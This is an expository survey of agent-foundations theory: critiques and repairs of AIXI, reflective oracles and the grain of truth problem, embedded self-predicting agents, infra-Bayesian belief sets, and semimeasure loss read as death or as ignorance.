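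Excluding such traps does not solve the problem. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent types a 20-bit password, and a wrong attempt returns the agent to the start, so no mistake is permanent. The environment has a short description, and an agent that knew the password would need only about twenty actions. An agent that doesn't know it has to try about half a million passwords on average, and each additional bit doubles that number while lengthening the description by one bit. So no regret bound can be polynomial in the description length and the time needed to get from one state to another. Kosoy attributes the problems with traps and passwords to the usual definition of a guarantee, not to AIXI.

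The lack of realizability may be a fault in the agent itself. A realistic agent can consider only hypotheses it has enough compute to simulate, and these do not include the real world. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions.

The third problem is that AIXI's reward is part of what it observes, but people also value things they will never observe. Someone who wants fewer people to suffer from malaria, for example, cares about people they will never meet. One workaround is to score each history of observations by the average utility of the worlds consistent with it. Kosoy objects that this average mixes different universes, whereas a guarantee should concern the actual one. Agents with different sensors would also have utility functions defined over different things, so nobody could say whether their preferences were aligned.

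Kosoy calls the fourth problem Cartesian privilege. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program that turns the agent's actions into its observations. Physicists instead look for simple equations governing particles or fields, and the equations for the colors at each point of a person's retina would be extremely complicated. A program for AIXI can simulate physics and then pick out the agent's sensors, but the bridge rule that picks them out makes the program longer. Kosoy's physicalist theory removes the agent's viewpoint from the hypotheses.

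Finally, AIXI defines an ideal agent but does not help researchers recognize a real one. Finding a utility function that a system's behavior maximizes does not show that the system is an agent, because any behavior maximizes the function that rewards exactly that behavior. Even a machine that does nothing would count as a perfect agent that wants to do nothing. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from arguments of this kind that behavior alone essentially cannot reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy disagrees, and needs a better method because the agenda aims to have an AI learn human values by treating humans as agents.

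### What the embedded-agency critique rejects

Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and can hold all of it in mind. Emmy has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about herself and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of Emmy.

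"Embedded Agency" objects that AIXI succeeds by being much larger than any world it considers, which no embedded agent can be. The paper does not object that AIXI is impossible to run, since the theory it seeks would not need to be runnable either, as long as it explained something about agents that are. It also notes that AIXI's bound on prediction loss does not require realizability, but every known optimality result for its actions does. Without realizability, a Bayesian agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages or hidden variables may be arbitrarily bad.

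In their most striking example, which concerns what it means to choose, an agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "taking the 5 yields x, and taking the 10 yields y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the 10. Let P be the false-looking statement "taking the 5 yields 5, and taking the 10 yields 0".

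1. Suppose P is provable. The agent, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. The agent then does not take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true.
3. Both halves of P are therefore true. This reasoning is itself a proof that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. Löb's theorem states that any statement with this property is provable.

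P is therefore provable, and an agent that searches long enough takes the 5. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof is valid. AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its next action as a free input rather than a fact it could deduce.

The two critiques overlap, but they do not reject the same agent.

| Feature of AIXI | Kosoy | Demski and Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|
| The true environment is among the hypotheses | Rejects it | Reject it |
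| The agent stands outside the world | Rejects it because it distorts simplicity | Reject it mainly because it hides what choosing means |
| Computation is unlimited | Wants algorithms with realistic resource limits | Do not need a theory that can run, but reject agents that know every consequence of their beliefs |
| Values concern observations | Rejects it | Ask how values survive a change in the agent's picture of the world |
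| The agent maximizes expected utility | Keeps it | Doubt that an embedded agent has a well-defined function to maximize |

Kosoy defends expected utility mainly on the grounds that much successful theory is built on it. Demski and Garrabrant spend much of their survey on problems outside Kosoy's list, such as how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor and how it can avoid creating parts of itself that work against it. A theory could therefore solve all five of Kosoy's problems and still leave much of embedded agency open.

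### The case for repairing AIXI

Wyeth argues in *AIXI Agent foundations* for making AIXI theory a central paradigm. Wyeth expects that researchers can fix many of its alleged limitations within the theory and that others never arise in practice.

Part of the argument is that AIXI describes agents at the right level of detail for safety research. Wyeth compares approaches by how much access to an AI's internals they assume. Researchers who use singular learning theory study the fine structure of a network during training and try to control how it generalizes, mainly by choosing its training data. Wyeth worries that this approach is too detailed, because people don't know which generalizations to select and may not get a second attempt. Researchers who study natural latents assume little access at first and try to gain more by uncovering the concepts in a model. Wyeth likes this strategy but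 thinks progress will be hard.

AIXI falls between these two. Its designers can see its predictions and specify its reward, but its world model remains a black box. Wyeth finds this fairly close to current practice, because a pretrained language model outputs explicit probabilities while its workings remain mostly opaque. The resemblance weakens after reinforcement learning, which trains behavior directly and, as Wyeth concedes, exposes no explicit planning.

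One critic, who otherwise likes the theory, replied that it leaves out inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. AIXI pursues its reward by definition, so the problem cannot arise in its usual form. Wyeth answered that AIXI still has to learn how its environment produces rewards. A bad prior could leave it stuck with a false belief about this, and it might then behave much like a network that had learned the wrong goal.

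This answer covers only part of the problem. An AIXI with a false belief about rewards would change its behavior if the belief were corrected, while a network with a different goal might model its reward perfectly and still pursue something else. Wyeth also argues that a network trained for reward on a very wide range of tasks should come to pursue reward in general. That may be right, but it is a conjecture about training, which theorems about AIXI do not address. Wyeth accepts that the theory leads people to think less about alignment and more about control, because results about AIXI hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all.

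### The grain of truth problem

The most developed repair to AIXI concerns worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but AIXI's own behavior is harder to compute than that. If two AIXIs play a game, neither one's hypotheses include the other, so the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth does not apply.

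Game theorists say that a player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players in an infinitely repeated game have such priors and respond optimally to their beliefs, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone.

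Small sets of strategies can have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One strategy has no fixed round, so it defects only after the opponent does. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, the best response is also in the set. The set loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

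*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategies one at a time does not work. Suppose that player 2's hypotheses lack player 1's best response, and we add it. Player 2 now has different beliefs and may have a different best response, which player 1's hypotheses may lack. Adding that one changes player 1's best response, and so on. The solution has to be a set that already contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

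Direct simulation also fails, since player 1 would simulate player 2 simulating player 1 without end. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because a machine with one can determine what ordinary programs do, but not what other machines with the same oracle do.

### How reflective oracles restore it

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, introduced an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the device itself. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, a question consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle O must satisfy two conditions:

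$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0$$

Here $\lambda_T^O(b \mid x)$ is the probability that T outputs the bit b when it can consult O. If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle avoids paradoxes because it can answer at random. A machine could query the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer either way would be wrong. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case, so there is no contradiction.

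The oracle also handles machines that may never finish. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must return 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, but either answer is allowed between these values. By querying the oracle at many values of p, a machine can find where the answers change and use that point as the probability of a 1. This divides the missing 0.2 arbitrarily between the two outputs and turns a semimeasure into a probability distribution.

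Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build a version of AIXI that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. The hypotheses are all environments that a machine with access to O can compute. A Bayesian mixture of them is also something that such a machine can compute, so the mixture is in the class and dominates every member of it. To choose between actions α and β, the agent considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability

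$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}$$

where V is the best expected reward after each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. If α is better, the oracle has to say yes, and if β is better, it has to say no. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. Exact ties, which make optimal behavior so hard to compute for ordinary AIXI, therefore do no harm. The whole agent is a machine with access to O, and so environments that contain such agents are in the class.

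Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm fills in a table of approximate answers to the first question, then the first two, and so on, backtracking whenever it can't extend a table consistently. Each entry eventually settles. Although the oracle predicts arbitrary machines, its random answers leave out enough information that nobody can use it to solve the halting problem.

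A grain of truth is still not enough for agents to play well if they don't know what game they are in. In matching pennies, player 1 wins a round if the two coins show the same side, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, and either player could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. Leike and colleagues show that dogmatic priors, under which any deviation seems likely to bring zero reward from then on, can keep both players in these patterns forever.

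Thompson sampling avoids this outcome. A Thompson-sampling agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. If every agent does this, the probability that any given agent is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The agents need not learn what would happen in situations that never come up. If some mistakes are irreversible, random exploration may disable the agents.

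Kosoy's more basic objection is that the proof requires all the agents to use the same reflective oracle. There are many such oracles, because the undetermined answers can differ, so in effect someone has to coordinate the design of every agent in advance. This seems a serious obstacle if competing developers build the agents. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with a reflective oracle still have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

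### Embedded versions of AIXI

Three papers from 2025 study AIXI-like agents that predict their own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct way of embedding AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs, but the paper's "joint AIXI" applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if the same laws had produced both.

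They test the joint predictor in an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequence of actions, the predictor never converges to predicting that the reward will match the action, and the total probability it gives to the observed rewards falls to zero. AIXI's usual predictor cannot fail this way because it always gives the copying environment at least a fixed weight. The joint predictor can fail because dominance applies only to sequences that a program can generate, and no program generates this sequence of actions.

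Using normalized M, which has no missing probability, removes the failure in every deterministic environment. It is an open question whether a similar result holds in random environments. The theorem also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own and may never produce the harmful sequence, so it is not known whether it would behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version with a reflective oracle, partly because it comes with an algorithm whose outputs converge on the agent's behavior.

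An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behavior from a mixture of policies and looks only one step ahead. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed it in 2023, but their convergence proof assumed that the mixture gives weight to the agent's own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, uses a reflective oracle to construct a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

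Meulemans and colleagues give their agents hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses include universes that contain such agents. The agents therefore learn to predict one another and approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's beliefs fit what it observes and its policy is best given those beliefs.

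The same paper proves that another kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, exists. It answers questions about a single predictor, a universal mixture over machines that can consult the oracle itself. Like Solomonoff's prior, it leaves out the probability of machines that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle would distribute that probability arbitrarily. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so none can plan over an infinite future. Agents still approach equilibrium if they plan further and further ahead with shrinking errors, but they may not if their planning depth is fixed. For some universal machine and some computable environment, an agent with fixed planning depth never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. This result also covers Self-AIXI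 and refutes a conjecture of Catt and colleagues.

An agent that predicts itself along with the world can treat its own action as evidence. Suppose a policy and an environment both rely on the same 1,000-bit subroutine, perhaps because the environment contains a similar agent. Describing the two separately takes about 2,000 bits for the subroutine, but describing them jointly takes only 1,000. Under the Solomonoff prior, this universe has roughly $2^{1000}$ times the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such correlations can be arbitrarily strong, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

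In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent can then treat its own cooperation as strong evidence that the copy cooperates, and so choose to cooperate. To get from correlation to cooperation, the agent must use evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects and recommends defection. The theorem shows that the prior contains the correlation, but not which decision rule is right.

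The agents must also always give every action a positive probability. Otherwise, conditioning on an action the agent is sure not to take would mean dividing zero by zero, a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant had pointed out. Because the agent is uncertain about its own policy, it can compare actions without the misleading proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that both constructions require all agents to share an oracle. Kosoy's objection therefore still applies. They also note that the agents are uncomputable and that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth. The equilibrium is also weak, because for any deterministic policy in any environment, some dogmatic beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. Self-prediction may make this worse, since the agent can take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.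 How such an agent could safely modify itself remains open.

### Which results apply to other theories

Most of the theories of agency considered here are defined by how they differ from AIXI, but not every research agenda starts from it. The definition of a natural latent involves no actions or rewards, so AIXI is not an obvious comparison for it.

A result about AIXI applies to another theory only if that theory shares the assumptions used in the result's proof. The argument from traps requires only two environments and an irreversible first choice, so it rules out a useful regret bound over all computable environments for any agent. The results about dogmatic priors apply more narrowly, to agents that maximize expected reward under a universal prior, and they depend on a particular choice of machine. They carry over to the embedded versions of AIXI, but not automatically to agents with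 a different prior or decision rule. The failure of joint AIXI's predictor applies even less widely, since ordinary AIXI does not share it.

Reflective oracles show that a Bayesian agent can have a correct hypothesis about a world that contains equally powerful agents. Self-reference alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject realizability. Both critiques have another reason, which is that a real agent has too little computing power to represent the world that contains it.

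## Missing probability and infra-Bayesian belief sets

An agent too small to represent its world has no hypothesis that is exactly true. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The Solomonoff prior M also leaves open the probability it loses to programs that stop printing, and Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting that loss as ignorance. If this is the same kind of ignorance as in infra-Bayesianism, infra-Bayesians could use results about M, and researchers studying AIXI could use infra-Bayesian results.

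### Beliefs as sets of distributions

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which every hypothesis the forecaster considers is false. The forecaster assumes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias, but the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the forecaster gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run contains only the other side. The forecasts swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

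In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of a single coin flip, where the set contains all probabilities between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent values each policy at its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and picks the policy with the highest such value. If the interval is for heads, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.30 and a ticket that pays $1 on tails is worth $0.55. Together the tickets pay exactly $1, but their separate values add up to $0.85.

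The same essay on Bayesianism uses a bet to show why someone might want such a rule. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, and each question is equally likely to have either answer. The player can refuse to bet, but otherwise wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to whether he is right, so the bet looks favorable. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. If Omega always does so, Bob's expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of about 48 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way in which Omega might choose. She refuses because the worst case for betting is negative, while refusing has a value of zero. A Bayesian who suspected Omega of choosing this way would also refuse.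 The example therefore shows how a Bayesian can lose by lacking the right hypothesis, which infra-Bayesians expect to be normal.

An agent can hold many such sets as rival hypotheses, with a prior weight on each. It evaluates a policy by taking the policy's worst-case value in each set and averaging these values using the prior weights. A hypothesis no longer has to describe the world completely to be true, because the true distribution only has to lie inside the set.

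### A rule for the even bits

Kosoy's standard example is an endless sequence of bits in which the even bits follow a rule, such as always being 0, and the odd bits do not. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every even bit is 0 with certainty. The set places no restriction on the odd bits, which may even be uncomputable. Averaging over the set would give a single distribution, with definite and possibly false predictions about the odd bits.

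In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy argues that such false predictions can prevent a Bayesian from learning even the regular part. For example, suppose that every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1. Hypothesis A says that every even bit is 0, but gives each odd bit only a 0.1 probability of being 1. Hypothesis B treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Each pair of bits then has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.25 under B. After ten pairs, the odds of B over A have grown by a factor of about 9,500, and the agent has nearly abandoned A's correct rule for the even bits because A was wrong about the odd ones.

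M would quickly learn this sequence because a short program prints it. A sequence whose odd bits are uncomputable is harder for M, because no computable distribution generates it and Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not apply.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) settled this case for rules that determine the selected bits exactly. Suppose a computable rule reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If its predictions are always right and it makes infinitely many of them, then the probability that normalized M gives to the predicted bits tends to 1. Normalized M spreads the missing probability over the possible next bits. The result holds even if the other bits are arbitrary. For example, each even bit may copy an arbitrary bit before it, or a label may be determined by an image that no simple process generated.

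The proof compares the programs that break the rule at the next bit with all the programs that fit the history.

1. Cut off every program as soon as its output breaks the rule. Because the rule is computable, a machine can detect that moment.
2. Each of these programs now prints one finite string and stops. The combined weight of those that first go wrong after a history x is therefore at most about $2^{-K(x)}$.
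3. Along any infinite sequence, $2^{-K(x)}$ becomes negligible compared with M(x), because a program that has to stop after x also has to encode where x ends.
4. The share of the weight on the wrong bit therefore tends to zero.

Lattimore and colleagues took the third step from an unpublished proof by other mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of that proof. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026), their paper, uses a different argument, based on a game in which two players gradually assign probability to strings. This argument also gives convergence rates. For every exponent above 1, the errors on the selected bits, each raised to that power, have a finite sum. But the bound is exponential in the length of the rule's program, whereas Solomonoff's bound for a whole computable sequence is linear. For classifiers that run within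 a fixed time limit, the bound improves to polynomial.

The errors themselves can have an infinite sum, even for a rule as simple as copying the previous bit. This matters for long-range forecasts because the predictor can become confident that a rule holds at the next step without ever becoming confident that it holds at all later steps. Suppose every even bit is 0. For some sequences of odd bits, the predicted chance that the next even bit is 1 tends to zero, yet the predicted chances of 0 at each later even bit have a product of zero. Such sequences of odd bits are rare, since every computable distribution gives the set of them probability zero.

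### Random rules, actions and limited computation

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to random rules, such as one that gives every even bit a 70 percent chance of being 1. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) had taken another approach to partial rules three years before infra-Bayesianism began. It starts from the copied-bits problem and defines an incomplete model as a convex set of distributions. One such model requires only that each of three readings has a probability of at least 0.1, which is true of any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30 percent of the time. For any countable collection of incomplete models that meet a technical condition, Kosoy proves that some forecaster converges to every model that the true distribution satisfies. The forecaster uses prices in a market of imaginary gamblers as its forecasts,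 a method adapted from logical induction, and is not a Bayesian mixture.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtains a similar result for a Solomonoff-style predictor whose hypotheses may consult a reflective oracle. An incomplete model here consists of a computable lower bound l and upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the history. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at time t to the permitted interval. If the true distribution $\mu$ respects the bounds, then

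$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \le (K(l,u) + C)\ln 2$$

where C does not depend on the model. Apart from the contribution of C, a model with a 100-bit description allows at most about 3,500 expected forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1. A random rule is the case in which l and u coincide on the selected bits, and are 0 and 1 on the others.

The proof constructs a hypothesis that repeats the predictor's own forecast when it lies in the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearest endpoint. The hypothesis also copies the predictor on the unruly bits, so it does equally well there. Dominance limits how much it can gain on the remaining bits, which limits how often the predictor's forecasts can fall outside the interval. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory* calls the copying device Vovk's trick. The trick works with a reflective oracle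 because hypotheses that use the predictor's forecasts belong to the predictor's own class. M's class is not guaranteed to contain such hypotheses, since M's predictions are harder to compute than the hypotheses in its class. The question about random rules remains open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

Kosoy's objection therefore holds for many Bayesian agents but not all, because a Bayesian mixture can learn a partial rule if its hypothesis class contains enough hypotheses of the right kind.

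These theorems concern prediction and give no guarantee about actions. Suppose an agent has learned to predict the even bits perfectly, but its reward also depends on the odd ones. A Bayesian agent acts on whatever probabilities its prior supplies for the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian agent maximizes its worst-case expected utility over its belief set, and if the true environment is in that set, its expected utility is at least the worst-case value it calculated. When the agent has to learn which set is correct, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures its regret against the worst-case value of the true set, which is an easier target than the value of the best policy in hindsight.

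The theorems also don't give an algorithm that anyone can run. Normalized M is uncomputable, Kusum's predictor needs an oracle, and Kosoy's 2017 paper ignores how much computation is required. Infra-Bayesians have made more progress with smaller problems. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* analyzes how much an agent can lose under hypotheses that it can barely distinguish from its current estimate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes working agents that represent a belief set by finitely many extreme points, since the other points never determine the worst case.

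### Where M withholds probability

The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues requires normalization. They construct a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the one before it, but the probability that the unnormalized M assigns to the correct even-numbered bit does not converge to 1.

The construction uses the missing probability. For a chosen number n, it builds a string one bit at a time. Whenever the running estimate of M gives one of the two continuations a weight above $2^{-n}$, it appends the other bit. Each step uses up at least $2^{-n}$ of the available weight, so the process ends with a string z whose two continuations have a combined weight of at most $2^{1-n}$. But a program can carry out this process given only n, so M(z) is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, which is far larger than $2^{1-n}$ when n is large. Nearly all the weight at z therefore belongs to programs that print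 nothing after z. Joining such strings and doubling every bit produces the required sequence.

Here M leaves some probability unassigned rather than assigning it to the wrong bit. M's probability for the wrong bit is never larger than normalized M's, which tends to zero. Suppose we read each forecast as an interval from M's probability for the correct bit to one minus its probability for the wrong bit. The upper end tends to 1 but the lower end does not, so the interval can stay wide even though a simple rule determines the bit. An infra-Bayesian who had learned the rule would have no uncertainty about these bits and might have complete uncertainty about the odd ones.

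Lattimore and colleagues prove this failure for Solomonoff priors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think it also occurs for some, but not all, other universally dominant semimeasures.

### Death or ignorance

For a semimeasure $\nu$, the semimeasure loss at a history x is

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

where a ranges over the possible next symbols. Wyeth and Hutter prove that these losses determine a unique probability distribution over finite and infinite histories together, in which $L_\nu(x)$ is the probability that the history ends at exactly x. On the death reading, the agent's interaction with the world really does end there, and someone has to decide what an ended history is worth. AIXI's usual value function counts the rewards received up to that point.

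Under the ignorance interpretation, the history continues, but $\nu$ gives no information about how. The belief is then the core of $\nu$, which is the credal set that $\nu$ represents. Informally, each member of the core distributes the probability lost at x in some way among the infinite continuations of x.

The Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, defines expected utility for such a belief. For a utility function f with no negative values it is

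$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db$$

The formula adds up, over all thresholds b, the weight $\nu$ gives to histories with utility at least b. For example, one simple semimeasure loses half its probability before the first bit and otherwise behaves like a fair coin. Under this semimeasure, a ticket that pays 1 if the first bit is 1 has a Choquet value of 1/4, as does a ticket that pays 1 if the first bit is 0, yet a certain payment of 1 has a value of 1. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that, for bounded utilities, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the core, which is the value the infra-Bayesian decision rule uses.

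The two readings can recommend different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent repeatedly chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to the number it chose. Each time it chooses 2, there is a chance of one half that the environment terminates before paying. The reward at step t counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. Always choosing 1 is safe and is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Under the death reading, an agent that always chooses 2 receives its reward at step t with probability $2^{-t}$, so the value is

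$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and the safe action is better. Under the ignorance reading, the rewards continue after $\nu$ stops predicting. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 forever. The loss at step t has probability $2^{-t}$, and the remaining rewards of 1 are worth $2^{1-t}$, which adds

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{1-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

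for a total of 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that this value is higher than under the death reading, but the increase is enough to make the risky action better.

Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the readings agree.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Reading of the loss | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Death | 0 | 1/3 |
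| 0 and 1 | Ignorance | 0 | 1/3 |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are always equal if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. If 0 is not a possible reward, or some rewards are negative, the two values can differ. Adding a constant to every reward never changes which policy is best under the ignorance reading, but it can under the death reading, because it changes how much the agent would lose by dying. If all rewards are negative, death becomes attractive under the death reading.

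Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss corresponds to an agent's chance of dying. Interpreting the loss as ignorance also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate its Choquet value from below. The usual value is not guaranteed to have this property when rewards can be negative.

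### How a core differs from an infra-Bayesian belief

A core evaluated by its worst case has the form of the simplest infra-Bayesian belief, which Kosoy and Appel call a crisp infradistribution. The correspondence also holds for mixtures, because the Choquet integral of a weighted sum of semimeasures is the weighted sum of their Choquet integrals, and an infra-Bayesian agent likewise averages the worst cases of its hypotheses. Both correspondences follow from the definitions and the theorem about the Choquet integral.

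The correspondence does not work in reverse, because many infra-Bayesian beliefs are not the core of any semimeasure of M's kind. One example is the belief that every even bit is 0 and the odd bits may be anything. It includes distributions in which the first bit is certainly 0 and others in which it is certainly 1, so a matching semimeasure would have to give both possible first bits a weight of zero. All its probability would then be missing, and its core would contain every distribution, including those in which the second bit is 1. Probability that a semimeasure loses at one bit places no constraint on any later bit, so a semimeasure cannot leave the odd bits completely free and still fix the even ones.

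Infra-Bayesian beliefs also contain extra information that agents need for updating. Take the semimeasure that loses half its probability at the start. Each distribution in its core is half fair coin and half an arbitrary distribution. After ten zeros, conditioning each distribution separately gives probabilities for another zero that range from about 0.0005 to 0.9995. Suppose the agent knows in advance that it will lose $1 if the first bit is 1, and that after ten zeros it can accept a bet that wins $2 if the next bit is 1 and loses $1 if it is 0. The best plan is to accept, because the bet is favorable under the fair-coin half and the arbitrary half can cost the agent $1 with or without the bet. But if the agent conditions every distribution after seeing ten zeros, the bet's worst case is an almost certain loss, so the agent refuses.

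To prevent such reversals, Kosoy and Appel let a belief contain distributions that are each multiplied by a scale factor and paired with a constant, which is added to the expected utility. The factor is the probability of the observed branch, and the constant is the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. In the example, the constant includes the dollar lost when the first bit is 1, so the updated agent still accepts.

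Wyeth and Hutter's agent avoids this problem differently. They prove that its Choquet value is an ordinary expectation over finite and infinite histories, where each finite history gets the utility of its worst continuation. But because these histories include the agent's actions, the worst continuation may contain actions that the agent's policy would never choose, whereas an infra-Bayesian worst case normally varies only how the environment responds to the policy.

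An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also mark an event as impossible by assigning it an empty set, whose worst-case utility counts as infinite. Kosoy uses this in Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it predicts that the agent will not take a second box containing $1,000. The agent allows for any prediction but treats a false one as impossible. The worst case is then always a correct prediction, so taking only the first box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000. The method can fail if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. A core cannot express impossibility this way because it always contains at least one distribution.

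Reading M's missing probability as ignorance about the world is only an analogy, and the evidence from prediction counts against it. Some of the probability is missing because programs have stopped for good, and normalized M, which redistributes it, can learn rules that M does not fully learn. Lattimore and colleagues add that normalized M's predictions are no harder to compute than M's, since both are limit computable. By contrast, an infra-Bayesian leaves the odd bits open because no available hypothesis describes them, and normalizing would only invent probabilities for them. Wyeth and Hutter themselves say that reading the missing probability as ignorance does not justify planning for the worst case, and they suggest looking for a well-justified normalization instead.

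## Logical induction and the universal semimeasure

Infra-Bayesian agents leave a question open when they have no hypothesis that answers it. A person can also be uncertain despite having the right hypothesis, because they lack the time to work out what it predicts. A short program prints the digits of π, and M uses whatever that program would eventually print, however long the calculation takes. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) points out that people have to reason differently about the $10^{100}$th digit. Most would give each possible value a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. Someone who knows how common primes are might give an untested number near $10^{100}$ a 1 in 230 chance of being prime.

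Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this logical uncertainty. Yuan lists three conditions for coherent probabilities: a trivial truth has probability 1, equivalent statements have equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it has probability 1 from the start. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure only about sentences that the axioms leave undecided, which excludes claims about particular digits of π.

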